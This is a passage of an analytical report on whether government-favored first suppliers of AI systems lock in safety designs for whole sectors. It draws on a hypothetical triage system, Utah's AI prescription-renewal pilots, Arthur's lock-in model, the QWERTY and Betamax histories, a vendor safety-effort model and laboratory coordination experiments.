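# Whether Early State-Favored AI Deployers Lock In Safety Architectures for Entire Sectors

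## What it would mean for a first deployer to fix an industry's safety design

Governments are often the first large customer for a new technology, and sometimes they also decide who may sell it. When a health ministry, an army or a licensing office picks one supplier early, that supplier starts work before its rivals and brings its own safeguards. Those safeguards may end with the contract, or hospitals may train for them and regulators may copy them until every later company has to build the same thing, whether or not it is the safest design. For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is which of these happens, under what conditions, and whether the designs that last tend to be safe.

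In this report, a state-favored early deployer is a supplier that enters a field first or nearly first, with help that a government withholds from others. A safety architecture is the technical and procedural safeguards that determine how a system fails, who can stop it and what people may use it for.

### The parts of a safety architecture

In an invented case, a national health service becomes the first buyer of an AI triage system, which reads patients' typed descriptions of their symptoms and recommends an ambulance, a doctor's appointment that day, or rest at home. The company selling it has trained the underlying model to refuse some requests, such as how much of a sedative to take. An input filter catches messages that mention suicide and sends them to a crisis line. An output filter blocks any reply telling someone with chest pain to wait. A monitoring program tracks overall traffic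 and raises an alarm if, for example, the share of ambulance cases halves overnight. A nurse approves every "rest at home" verdict before the patient sees it. If the servers go down or the model cannot classify a case, the patient joins the ordinary telephone queue as a fallback. The contract forbids using the system on children under two or to ration beds. The company keeps logs, and somebody has to decide who may read them.

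None of these parts is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the weaknesses of most of them. Developers can train a model against known attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones. Filters are very effective against accidental harm but remain vulnerable to some deliberate attacks. People who approve a machine's decisions tend to trust it more than they should (automation bias), and often cannot keep up with it. The usual advice is therefore "defence-in-depth", which means stacking several imperfect layers so that one catches what another misses.

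It is an architecture because of how its parts are combined. A rival triage system might have the same filters but no nurse, and send every doubtful case to an ambulance. The nurse-approved system fails when a tired nurse approves cases without checking them, while the rival fails by filling emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. Which is safer depends on staffing, the number of ambulances, and the patients, and a health service that has only run one of the systems may not know whether the other would be safer.

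Some limits on use exist only as contract language, while others depend on where and how the software runs. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), about the company's deal with the US defense department, lists contractual bans and a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses). A new supplier could copy the contract language much faster than the technical arrangement.

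### Forms of state favor

The forms of help differ in how directly they affect safety. An exclusive contract prevents rivals from selling to one large buyer for a fixed number of years. A first licence lets one company do what the law still forbids to others. A mandate requires hospitals or drivers to use a type of product that perhaps only one firm makes at the time. A subsidy pays for development that rivals must fund themselves. Privileged data, such as the health service's past triage records, gives one company training material that no competitor can buy. A supplier may also help write the rules. OpenAI, for example, reported that it would join a planned Department of War working group with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the Department's policy and operational staff.

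Subsidies and data help a company regardless of its safeguards. But for licences, mandates and rules, an official has to write what the product must do, and the first supplier may already have wording to offer.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes, for example, how the state let the company Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The Associated Press reports in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah officials waived those restrictions and the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

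The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's own proposal and safety protocol as a schedule that the company must follow. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can call in a physician, and the agreement excludes controlled substances. The company logs each decision point and reports monthly to the state.

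Doctronic, the favored supplier, wrote the safety architecture, and the state gave it legal force. The favor is otherwise slight. It lasts 12 months and carries no endorsement, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. Doctronic also wasn't the only company with a pilot. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covered pilots from four companies by October.

### Lock-in and its neighbors

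An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. This is true of a great deal of technology, so calling something path-dependent is a weak claim. Lock-in is a stronger claim, that a product or standard stays dominant because switching costs too much, even if buyers would choose differently when starting afresh. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a paper on AI's environmental risks, uses a stricter definition, in which a past choice effectively puts the alternatives out of reach. The looser definition is more useful for safety design, because switching to other safeguards is nearly always possible and we want to know how much it would cost.

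The clause about starting afresh matters too. A design that has dominated for thirty years because buyers still prefer it is not locked in.

A switching cost is the money, time, retraining and new approvals a buyer needs to change supplier. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, finds such costs wherever a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. The health service has trained its nurses on one product, connected it to its patient records and taken it through safety approval. These investments are part of the installed base, which is the units already in use and the skills and equipment around them. A large installed base also leads people to expect more sales, which attracts more buyers.

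Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, distinguish switching costs, which give a seller power over its existing customers, from network effects, which also give it power over everyone else because each user gains when others use the same product. Switching costs alone can therefore leave a health service stuck with its triage system while a private hospital remains free to buy another. Klemperer thinks government procurement policy matters more than usual in markets with network effects, because buyers there find it hard to coordinate.

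A de facto standard is a design that everyone follows in practice although no law or standards body requires it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses railway gauges to show how a single political event can settle a technical question. Before the American Civil War, railways in the United States used more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory sped the spread of one of them until it replaced the rest. A company's product can also become a de facto standard. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia built for its chips, which was at one point close to indispensable for training advanced AI models. The paper also cites a report that the Chinese firm DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA for some functions, which cast doubt on how indispensable it still was without anyone having to repeal a rule.

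### Three claims that people run together

"The first deployer has locked in the sector" can mean that the supplier stays, that its safety design stays, or that its design becomes a rule rivals must meet. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, though one can easily be true without the others.

A state can keep a supplier without keeping its original safety design. Doctronic's protocol plans to replace prior human review of every renewal with review of a monthly sample. If Utah extended the agreement for ten years on the same terms, it would keep Doctronic but lose the strongest human check in the original design.

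A safety architecture can also outlast the supplier that introduced it, even when no law requires it. Suppose the health service puts its triage contract out to tender again and a new company wins on price. The nurses' shifts, their training and the hospitals' liability insurance all assume that a nurse approves each "rest at home" verdict. The new company keeps that step because removing it would mean renegotiating all those arrangements.

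A legal rule can outlast both the company whose design it copied and the technical reason for that design. If Parliament wrote nurse approval into statute, the requirement would remain even if the company went bankrupt, or if it developed a monitor that caught more errors than tired nurses do. Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, in *Multi-mode standardisation*, distinguish standards set by committees, markets and governments. Buyers can abandon a market standard one at a time, whereas a legal rule holds until someone with authority changes it.

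The claim about rules is the hardest of the three to establish, because similar terms in two agreements don't show who chose them. Utah's second agreement went to Legion, a company that only renews psychiatric prescriptions. In a comparison of the two programs, the Utah Department of Commerce describes the same ban on controlled substances and the same use of phased human review. Legion's review numbers also match Doctronic's, with physicians checking the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 in retrospect. The state may have copied these terms from Doctronic's agreement, or state officials may have wanted them all along and Doctronic may have written its proposal to suit. Even if the state did reuse Doctronic's template, it modified it for Legion, whose terms exclude antipsychotics and benzodiazepines and require the AI to match physicians' decisions in more than 98% of cases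 in the first phase and more than 99% in the next.

Such templates may not last. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*, warn that standards tied to one AI system's architecture may not be useful for long, because the technology changes so fast. This is a good argument against writing such standards, but weaker evidence that officials will avoid writing them or will repeal them once they stop being useful.

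### The lock-in test and the safety test

The lock-in test is to ask what a later entrant would have to do to sell a different safety design, and who has the power to change the standard.

A first deployer's safety design is displaced once later entrants can sell a different one without having to match it, even if the original supplier is still in business or still the largest. Displacing it can be anywhere from trivial to nearly impossible. An entrant may only have to persuade buyers. It may have to pay to retrain them, or prove to a regulator that its design is equivalent to the older one, which is difficult if the design was meant to be different. It may need access to something the first supplier controls, in which case competition law sometimes helps (through the essential facilities doctrine). In the hardest case, it needs a new statute.

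In Utah, an entrant can propose its own benchmarks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office and the regulating agency must approve them before anyone signs an agreement, and outside evaluators will also vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. A newcomer can therefore still seek approval for an unusual design, but it will face more reviewers than Doctronic did.

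The Office's director can amend Doctronic's protocol in writing after consulting the state's licensing division. The state's doctors had less say. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the agreement had gone ahead without anyone consulting it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the opening phase, and that it looked forward to involving the Board more. Concentrating power in one small office makes a design easy to correct but equally easy to weaken, so the lock-in test cannot replace a judgment about safety.

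The safety test has three parts: whether the design was safer than the alternatives of its time, whether it improved with use, and whether people could repair known faults quickly.

"Of its time" means that the triage system should be compared with the telephone line it replaced and the other systems available that year, not with what engineers learned a decade later. People still disagree about what the alternative was. The Utah Medical Board holds that each refill requires reassessment and clinical judgment by a licensed practitioner. Doctronic bases its proposal on the observation that clinicians often renew prescriptions with no clinical interaction at all. The AI may be worse than the careful physician the Board describes but better than the hurried one in Doctronic's account. The usual measure, agreement between the AI and a reviewing physician, does not settle this either. It shows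 that the AI does what the physician would do, but it cannot reveal the cases where both are wrong.

Use leads to improvement only if somebody learns of errors and has a reason to act on them. Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse health outcomes it becomes aware of, which helps. But once physicians review only 5 or 10 percent of renewals instead of all of them, they have fewer chances to notice a mistake that no patient complains about.

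The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fixing problems after deployment is difficult because it disrupts operations. The triage company can correct a faulty filter in an afternoon if it runs its system centrally, but the same correction takes months if every hospital must approve each change. The approval procedure that causes this delay also protects against bad updates.

Whether an architecture is locked in is a separate question from whether it is good. An excellent architecture may become locked in, and rivals may easily replace an architecture with a worse one.

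Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of these tests. Economic models show that lock-in can follow from stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, though with small groups and low stakes. Histories of technology cover the full course of a design, including its displacement, but nobody can rerun events with a different first supplier. Klemperer notes that Liebowitz and Margolis contest the details of even the standard example, the story that the QWERTY keyboard beat a better rival. Statistics on purchasing and medical devices give frequencies, but they track companies and products more easily than safeguards. Records from the minority of disputes that reach court show what a rival had to do to enter. AI deployments are the most direct evidence, but most are only a few years old.

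## Economic models of when a head start becomes permanent

Whether a head start lasts depends on how much each sale improves a product and how strongly later buyers would have preferred something else. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of this in the 1980s, and much of the later argument about lock-in builds on or attacks it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can lead an economy to settle on a technology even if a more efficient one exists, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

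### Two buyers, two technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind that article, models two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, when their old equipment gives out, so they cannot wait to see how the technologies develop. Each buyer chooses the technology worth more to it at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, and they arrive in random order. Both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, because use produces knowledge that goes into later versions.

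Suppose hospitals choose between two triage systems: A, in which a nurse approves every "rest at home" verdict, and B, which sends an ambulance for every doubtful case. Hospitals with plenty of nurses value A 2 units more than B, hospitals with plenty of ambulances value B 2 units more than A, and each adoption of a system raises its value by 0.1 units.

| Buyer | Worth of A | Worth of B |
|---|---|---|
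| Nurse-rich hospital | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |
| Ambulance-rich hospital | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |

An ambulance-rich hospital will therefore buy A when

8 + 0.1 × (adoptions of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (adoptions of B),

which happens once A leads by more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 adoptions. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule: the lead has to exceed the size of the buyer's preference divided by the gain from each adoption.

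Until one system leads by 21 purchases, each type of hospital buys its favorite, and each purchase is equally likely to move A's lead up or down by one. When A's lead reaches 21, the ambulance-rich hospitals switch to A. Every hospital now buys A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead. A random walk between two such barriers always hits one of them eventually, so one system takes all later sales. From an even start, this takes 441 purchases on average, and nobody can predict which system it will be.

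A government can remove the element of chance. If a health ministry orders 21 copies of A before anyone else has bought anything, every later hospital buys A, even if it would have preferred B. A smaller order only raises A's chance of winning, which equals A's distance from the barrier where B takes over divided by the distance between the two barriers. An order for 10 copies puts A 31 copies from B's barrier, and the barriers are 42 copies apart, so A's chance rises from 50% to 31/42, or about 74%.

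The order has this effect even if A is the wrong choice for nearly everybody. Suppose all the later hospitals are ambulance-rich. After 100 adoptions of A and none of B, the next hospital gets 18 units from A and only 10 from B, so it buys A. If the ministry had ordered B for the first 100 adoptions, that hospital would have got 20 units from B. Each later hospital is therefore 2 units worse off, even though it chose sensibly.

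Undoing this is expensive. A subsidy of just over 8 units would persuade that hospital to buy B, but the next one would need almost as much, and the payments would have to continue until A's lead had fallen back to 20, for a total of about 324 units. When A's lead was only 21, a little over 0.1 would have persuaded the next ambulance-rich hospital to buy B. Arthur concludes that once the market has locked in, small subsidies to the losing technology fail, while large ones may drive out the leader. A government with a clear favorite does better to support it at the start.

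All this assumes that the gains from adoption continue. If both systems stopped improving after 15 adoptions, A could never be more than 1.5 units ahead on experience, which is too little to overcome a preference of 2, so the hospitals would go on buying different systems. With a higher ceiling, if both systems reach it before either is 21 adoptions ahead, the original preferences decide again and the two share the market. If A reaches it while hardly anybody has used B, B may stay behind for lack of use. Strong differences between buyers also help both systems keep a share of the market. Arthur mentions two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which shared the market up to the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

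Arthur assumes that anyone may use either technology, so the market locks in a design rather than a company. The model is therefore more useful for predicting whether nurse approval would survive than whether its first seller would. But "worth" here means worth to the hospital, so if patients bear much of the harm, each adoption can make a system more attractive to buyers without making it any safer.

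### Dropping a good design after a bad start

Buyers in Arthur's model know what each technology is worth to them when they choose, but the first buyers of a safety-critical system usually don't. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* describes a model that Robin Cowan published in 1991 about technologies whose merits nobody yet knows. Each trial improves the technology and tells people more about how good it is. This is a version of the bandit problem, in which a gambler facing two slot machines with unknown odds learns only about the one he plays. Cowan also used models of this kind to explain how one reactor design came to dominate nuclear power.

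Suppose everyone knows that system A handles 55% of difficult calls correctly. System B is new, and the ministry thinks it is equally likely to handle 40% or 80% correctly. The average is 60%, so the ministry tries B first. B is actually the 80% system, but it has a one-in-five chance of getting its first difficult call wrong. If it does, the ministry lowers its estimate of B, because a 40% system is three times as likely to give a wrong answer as an 80% one. The ministry now thinks there is a 25% chance that B is the 80% system, which brings B's expected accuracy down to 50%. Since that is below A's 55%, the ministry goes back to A and learns nothing more about B.

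Giving up after one call is an exaggeration. A ministry that cared about future benefits would give B more chances, because what it learns helps every later patient. But unless it valued distant benefits as highly as immediate ones, it would still stop after a long enough run of bad luck. Meanwhile, each use of A improves A, so B has to look more promising to be worth trying again.

Rare failures cause the opposite mistake. A system with a fault that kills one patient in 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 cases without a death. The 1,250 renewals that physicians check individually in Utah would probably not expose such a fault either. A first deployer can therefore build a clean record and a lead before its worst failure happens.

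Liebowitz and Margolis treat Cowan's result as a failing that could in principle be corrected, since a planner who counted the benefits to later users would experiment more. That gives a state a reason to pay for further trials of the design that currently looks worse, which is different from picking a winner early.

### Expectations, installed bases and owners

Arthur's model also leaves out prices and any thought of the future. Putting them back can make a head start either stronger or weaker.

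Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, start from network effects. When these are strong, a buyer has to guess how many others will join. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, points out that a system can then win merely because buyers expect it to. Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A government order may therefore influence adoption beyond the units it covers. If a ministry buys only five triage systems but announces that it will connect the national ambulance service to them, every hospital has a reason to expect the others to follow. Laboratory experiments can help show how groups form such expectations.

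An installed base adds the problem of who moves first. Suppose every hospital would gain if all of them left A for a new system, C. The first to leave can't easily exchange records with the rest until others follow, while the last to leave hardly has this problem. Each hospital may therefore wait for the others, which economists call excess inertia. The opposite problem, excess momentum, occurs when a few hospitals leave for their own reasons and those still on A lose support and partners, even though the move was not in the group's interest. A large installed base thus doesn't guarantee that an old safety design survives, and the design may be replaced too quickly. A dominant seller can keep a newcomer out permanently with a temporary price cut, or persuade buyers to wait by announcing a product early.

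Economists call a technology "sponsored" if someone owns it and can set its price. If A is sponsored, its owner can sell the first systems at a loss to get 21 ahead, and recover the money later. If B is an open design that anybody may copy, nobody has the same reason to do this for B, even if B is better. This puts many safeguards at a disadvantage, because they are procedures that nobody owns. No company can expect to profit from paying hospitals to adopt a rule that a nurse checks every case, since any competitor could then sell to those hospitals.

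Rivals can avoid a contest for dominance by making their products compatible. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) find that firms with similar installed bases choose compatibility as long as network effects are not too strong. If one firm pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller firm cuts its prices to close the gap, and both then have a reason to make their products compatible again. This keeps either from dominating. The result depends on firms starting from similar positions, and a large state order to one firm removes that condition.

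Farrell and Klemperer are less optimistic, and think that firms left alone probably seek incompatibility too often, because it can be more profitable even when it is inefficient, particularly for firms already ahead. They favor public policy that encourages compatibility. They also find that switching costs can encourage small-scale entry while discouraging sellers from trying to win each other's customers. A company with a different triage design might therefore survive by selling to newly opened hospitals without ever threatening the first supplier's hold on the rest.

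### Deciding before the evidence is in

If early events settle the outcome, a government has the most influence before it has much evidence about the competing technologies. In the triage example, the order that decides the outcome comes before any hospital has used either system. By the time patients' records show which design is safer, changing course may take hundreds of units of subsidy. Arthur adds that the eventual returns to a technology can be hard to work out even when a government tries.

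In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David warns that putting off technical standards to leave room for innovation does not stop de facto standards from emerging, and that these may turn out to be poor ones. Delay can also slow the use of technologies that have to work together. David recommends that governments assess conditions in detail, industry by industry, before they try to speed up or slow down adoption.

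Arthur suggests that a central authority could pay for the adoption of promising but less popular technologies, though he admits that exploring many of them is also costly. In the triage example, a ministry could order 10 copies of each system. A would have no lead, both would improve, and the ministry would have two sets of records to compare. It would also have to train staff for two systems, and some patients would get the worse one.

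### The keyboard and its critics

David's history of the QWERTY keyboard is the standard illustration of how a small lead can last. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with a keyboard layout that David considers more sensible.

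Touch typing changed this in the late 1880s, because people developed it on Remington's keyboard. A machine was now worth more if trained typists could use it, and a typist's training was worth more if offices had the right machine. Training costs also fell for everyone as the layout spread. Retraining a typist on another layout was expensive, but a manufacturer could change its keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

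Nurse approval could outlast the first triage supplier for the same reason, since a new company can add an approval screen more cheaply than a health service can retrain its staff.

QWERTY illustrates harmful lock-in only if a better keyboard was available. David's evidence for this includes US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that typists retrained on a layout patented by August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis call the case "highly problematic". Their wider complaint is that writers on path dependence establish something modest and then ask readers to accept something much stronger. They distinguish three degrees of it:

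- **First degree:** an early choice lasts but does no harm. Two triage systems are equally good, the ministry picks one, and everybody still uses it forty years later.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** people know of a better option that they could feasibly have, or knew of one when they chose, and still do not take it.

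They accept that the harmless and the merely unlucky cases are common. Only the avoidable errors show that a market has failed, and they think these are hard to find. If switching to a better triage system would cost more than it would save, keeping the old one is efficient in their sense, even if no hospital starting from scratch would choose it. The old system still counts as locked in under the definition used here, so calling a safety design locked in doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake or that replacing it now would be worthwhile.

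The ten-day figure would make QWERTY an avoidable error, but it also makes the story harder to believe. David says employers were reluctant to retrain typists because the typists could take the skill to another job. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, employers would have come out ahead before most typists left. It seems more likely that the figure is wrong than that employers passed up an easy gain for decades.

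Liebowitz and Margolis use the same reasoning against an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff grows faster and overtakes A's after 30 adoptions. Adopters choose A and stay with it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this is an avoidable error only if the adopters know little beyond their own next payoff, and someone else knows that B is better but fails to profit from it. An owner of B could pay early adopters to choose it and earn the money back from later ones. In their illustration, two landowners compete to attract firms to their sites. If 100 firms are expected, the owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090 units on inducements, and the owner of the worse site only up to 1,450.

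They also describe a head start that failed. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 the electronics company RCA started selling machines in the rival VHS format, advertising four hours of recording when Betamax offered two. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published Arthur's working paper, describes Betamax as the technologically better format. Liebowitz and Margolis find few real differences apart from cassette size, and the larger VHS cassette allowed longer recordings at the same picture quality. Sony's lead did not make up for Betamax's shorter recording time, the feature buyers cared about most.

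Their argument is strongest when the owner of a better option can charge for what makes it better. Recording time is easy to sell, but a triage system that prevents deaths mostly benefits patients, who do not choose it, and a hospital may pay only for the benefits that affect its own budget or liability. Government help, such as an exclusive contract or a first licence, may also stop the owner of a better system from entering at any price.

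Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes lack empirical support in private markets, but say that less is known outside them. David also cautions that the keyboard story cannot by itself establish how much of the world works this way. The dispute therefore leaves the question of state-favored deployers largely open. Sony is a useful comparison for a company that wins ordinary customers after a small public contract, but not for one that holds the only licence.

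### From lock-in to safety effort

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) starts with a supplier's decision about how much to spend on safety, which none of the models so far includes. Its model has a vendor that sells an AI system, a deployer (such as a hospital) that uses it, and a regulator that can punish harm only when it has evidence.

The vendor moves first, deciding how easy its system will be to audit and how much to spend on mitigation (work that reduces the chance of harm). The deployer buys the system if it meets the minimum auditability required for procurement, then decides how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, greater auditability and closer monitoring both raise the chance that usable evidence appears. The vendor pays a penalty only if there is such evidence.

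Switching costs matter once the deployer has built its work around the system. Evidence of harm is useful to a hospital that can demand compensation or credibly threaten to leave, but the threat is not credible if leaving is very expensive. Burnat and Davidson model this by dividing the share of its losses that a deployer can recover by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost. At *s* = 1 the deployer can recover half of what it could with no switching cost, and at *s* = 9 it can recover a tenth.

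Monitoring costs money, so a hospital that can do little with what it finds will monitor less. Less monitoring produces less evidence, so the vendor expects to pay fewer penalties and spends less on mitigation. When customers can act on evidence, the vendor also benefits from mitigation because a safer system gives them less reason to look for problems. It gains little from this if they hardly look anyway.

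The vendor still meets the procurement minimum because it cannot sell otherwise, but it goes no further because extra auditability costs money and makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society. A ministry that reads only the documents could not tell whether a vendor's customers can leave.

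In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. "Portability" means a low switching cost, and "audit exposure" measures how much independent auditors add to the vendor's risk of punishment.

| Setting | Switching cost | Audit exposure | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
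| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Monitoring falls to zero in the last setting because there is no harm left to detect. Burnat and Davidson used illustrative parameters, most of them set to 1, rather than estimating them from data, so the numbers show the direction of each effect but not its likely size in a real hospital.

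The last row combines both reforms, but the audit alone would have removed the harm, even with high lock-in. Burnat and Davidson prove that in this example an audit exposure above about 0.42 removes all harm at any switching cost. Portability alone has a smaller effect. Setting the switching cost to zero in their equations still leaves expected harm at about 0.21, compared with about 0.42 when the switching cost is infinite. Lock-in makes safety worse in this model, but the lack of independent evidence contributes more to the harm. Burnat and Davidson call lock-in an amplifier that the mechanism does not strictly need.

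The fall to zero results partly from the assumption that each unit of mitigation removes the same amount of risk until none remains. Real safeguards often deal with the easy failures first, so further mitigation removes less risk. An audit exposure of 1 is also nearly four times the chance of evidence that the vendor's auditability and the deployer's monitoring produce together in the portability setting. Real audits may contribute far less. Auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous, and such an audit would add little to the vendor's risk. Mandatory incident reports and liability for harm can also give a vendor reasons to mitigate without relying on its customers' vigilance, though reports help only if they are complete and someone acts on them.

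Portability is also hard to achieve in practice. *The Substitution Escrow Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) examines when a buyer of software sold as "compatible with" another product could really switch vendors. The shared interface must cover the behavior the buyer depends on. Someone other than the vendor must be able to test the claim of compatibility, and the vendor must not have sole control over how compatibility is defined. The buyer must also be able to move its data, settings and operating procedures, and to identify proprietary extras so that it can keep them separate. YugabyteDB, for example, is advertised as compatible with the widely used database PostgreSQL, but it is not designed to let customers move existing applications across unchanged. Similarly, a new triage system might accept the same requests as the old one even though the hospital could not transfer its alarm thresholds,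 logs and escalation procedures.

Because the model has a single vendor and takes the switching cost as given, it can't show whether a first deployer will lock in its customers. It also leaves out reputation, which could make a vendor more careful if it hopes to sell to other hospitals. Arthur's model explains how the lead arises, but no one in it makes decisions about safety. Combining the two models gives a plausible chain in which a state order creates a lead, the lead makes leaving more expensive, and the vendor then has less reason to invest in safety. The links rest on different assumptions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole chain.

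### When the models predict lock-in

The models predict lock-in when each new adoption keeps making a design more valuable and the first design's lead is large relative to later buyers' preference for an alternative. Lock-in is more likely when products are incompatible, when users' training suits only one design, and when users who want to switch each wait for others to do so first. It also requires that no sponsor can pay to establish the better alternative and recover the money. An exclusive order can create the lead and shape other buyers' expectations, and a first licence can keep out a rival that would otherwise pay to end that lead.

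Economic models do not predict lock-in when the gains from wider adoption run out before they outweigh differences in what buyers need, when rivals start level and make their products compatible, or when a newcomer can sell an improvement that buyers notice and will pay for. Subsidies and privileged access to data leave rivals free to sell, so other things equal, they should be weaker causes of lock-in than licences or mandates. They could still have the same effect if they let one company build a lead that no rival can afford to match.

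Burnat and Davidson's model predicts that vendors will put too little effort into safety when both customers cannot easily leave and evidence of harm depends on the vendor's cooperation. With a strong enough independent audit, a vendor would have reason to make its system safe even if a hospital could not switch to another vendor at all.

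## Controlled experiments on inferior standards and shared failures

Economists still argue about whether the design that lost to QWERTY was really better. A laboratory experiment avoids this dispute because the experimenter decides which option is better, and also how long it must wait before it can compete. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether a head start could trap people on the worse of two platforms.

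### Sixty markets without a trap

Eighty people played in groups of four, each with two members of each of two types, much like two buyers and two sellers. People earned more if they shared a platform with more of the other type and fewer of their own. Each market lasted 15 periods, and only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five. HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, reports that every market settled on the better platform. Even when the better platform arrived late and cost more to join, it reached 90% of the market in only four periods. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the paper's count of sixty markets, none of them stuck, and concludes that the theory "probably should be laid to rest".

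Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students, and their payoff tables show why players escaped the worse platform so easily. In one version, each of the four players earned 9 points a period if all used the better platform and 7 if all used the worse one. A player who left the worse platform alone earned only 1. But a buyer and a seller who left together still earned 7 each, so they lost no points by moving, while the pair they left behind dropped to 5 each and could get 9 by following.

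With these payoffs, the students also moved to the better platform almost every time. Heggedal and Helland then raised only one payoff, giving a seller who had both buyers to themselves on the worse platform 19 points instead of 8. Nobody is in that position when the whole group shares a platform, so standard theory predicts no effect. Yet where the worse platform had the head start, the better one's share stayed below 30% in the last ten periods, compared with over 80% under the original payoffs.

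Even this wasn't lock-in, because the groups never settled on the worse platform. By the final market, people were changing platform in 27% of their decisions, against 4% under the original payoffs. The head start had a small effect, making people 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform under the changed payoffs and about 9 points less likely, with more uncertainty, under the original ones. A first deployer could be in the same position as that lone seller. If its rivals move to a new safety design while some customers stay with the old one, it could charge those customers more and would have a reason not to move.

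Bozzo (2009) made the more basic objection that Hossain and Morgan left out what causes lock-in in Arthur's model. Payoffs in their experiment depend on who is on a platform now and do not grow with total past adoptions. Everyone also gains if everyone moves to the better platform, whereas Arthur's buyers disagree about which technology is best. A follow-up experiment, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), has a similar limit. Markets tipped to the more efficient platform even where theory allowed both to survive, but this result was for platforms that differed mainly in quality, not in whom they suited. These results are good evidence that a head start and the fear of moving alone don't trap four people who can all see the better option, but they don't cover the case where one design has improved through years of use and its rival has not.

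### Groups that sink to the worst outcome

van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, got nearly the opposite result from a game that is even simpler. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff, which in cents is

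60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort).

Everyone earns $1.30 if all players choose 7, and 70 cents if all choose 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and everybody prefers the one at 7. But a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns 10 cents.

In groups of 14 to 16, players' choices varied widely at first, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of players were choosing 1, including at least one in every group. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds.

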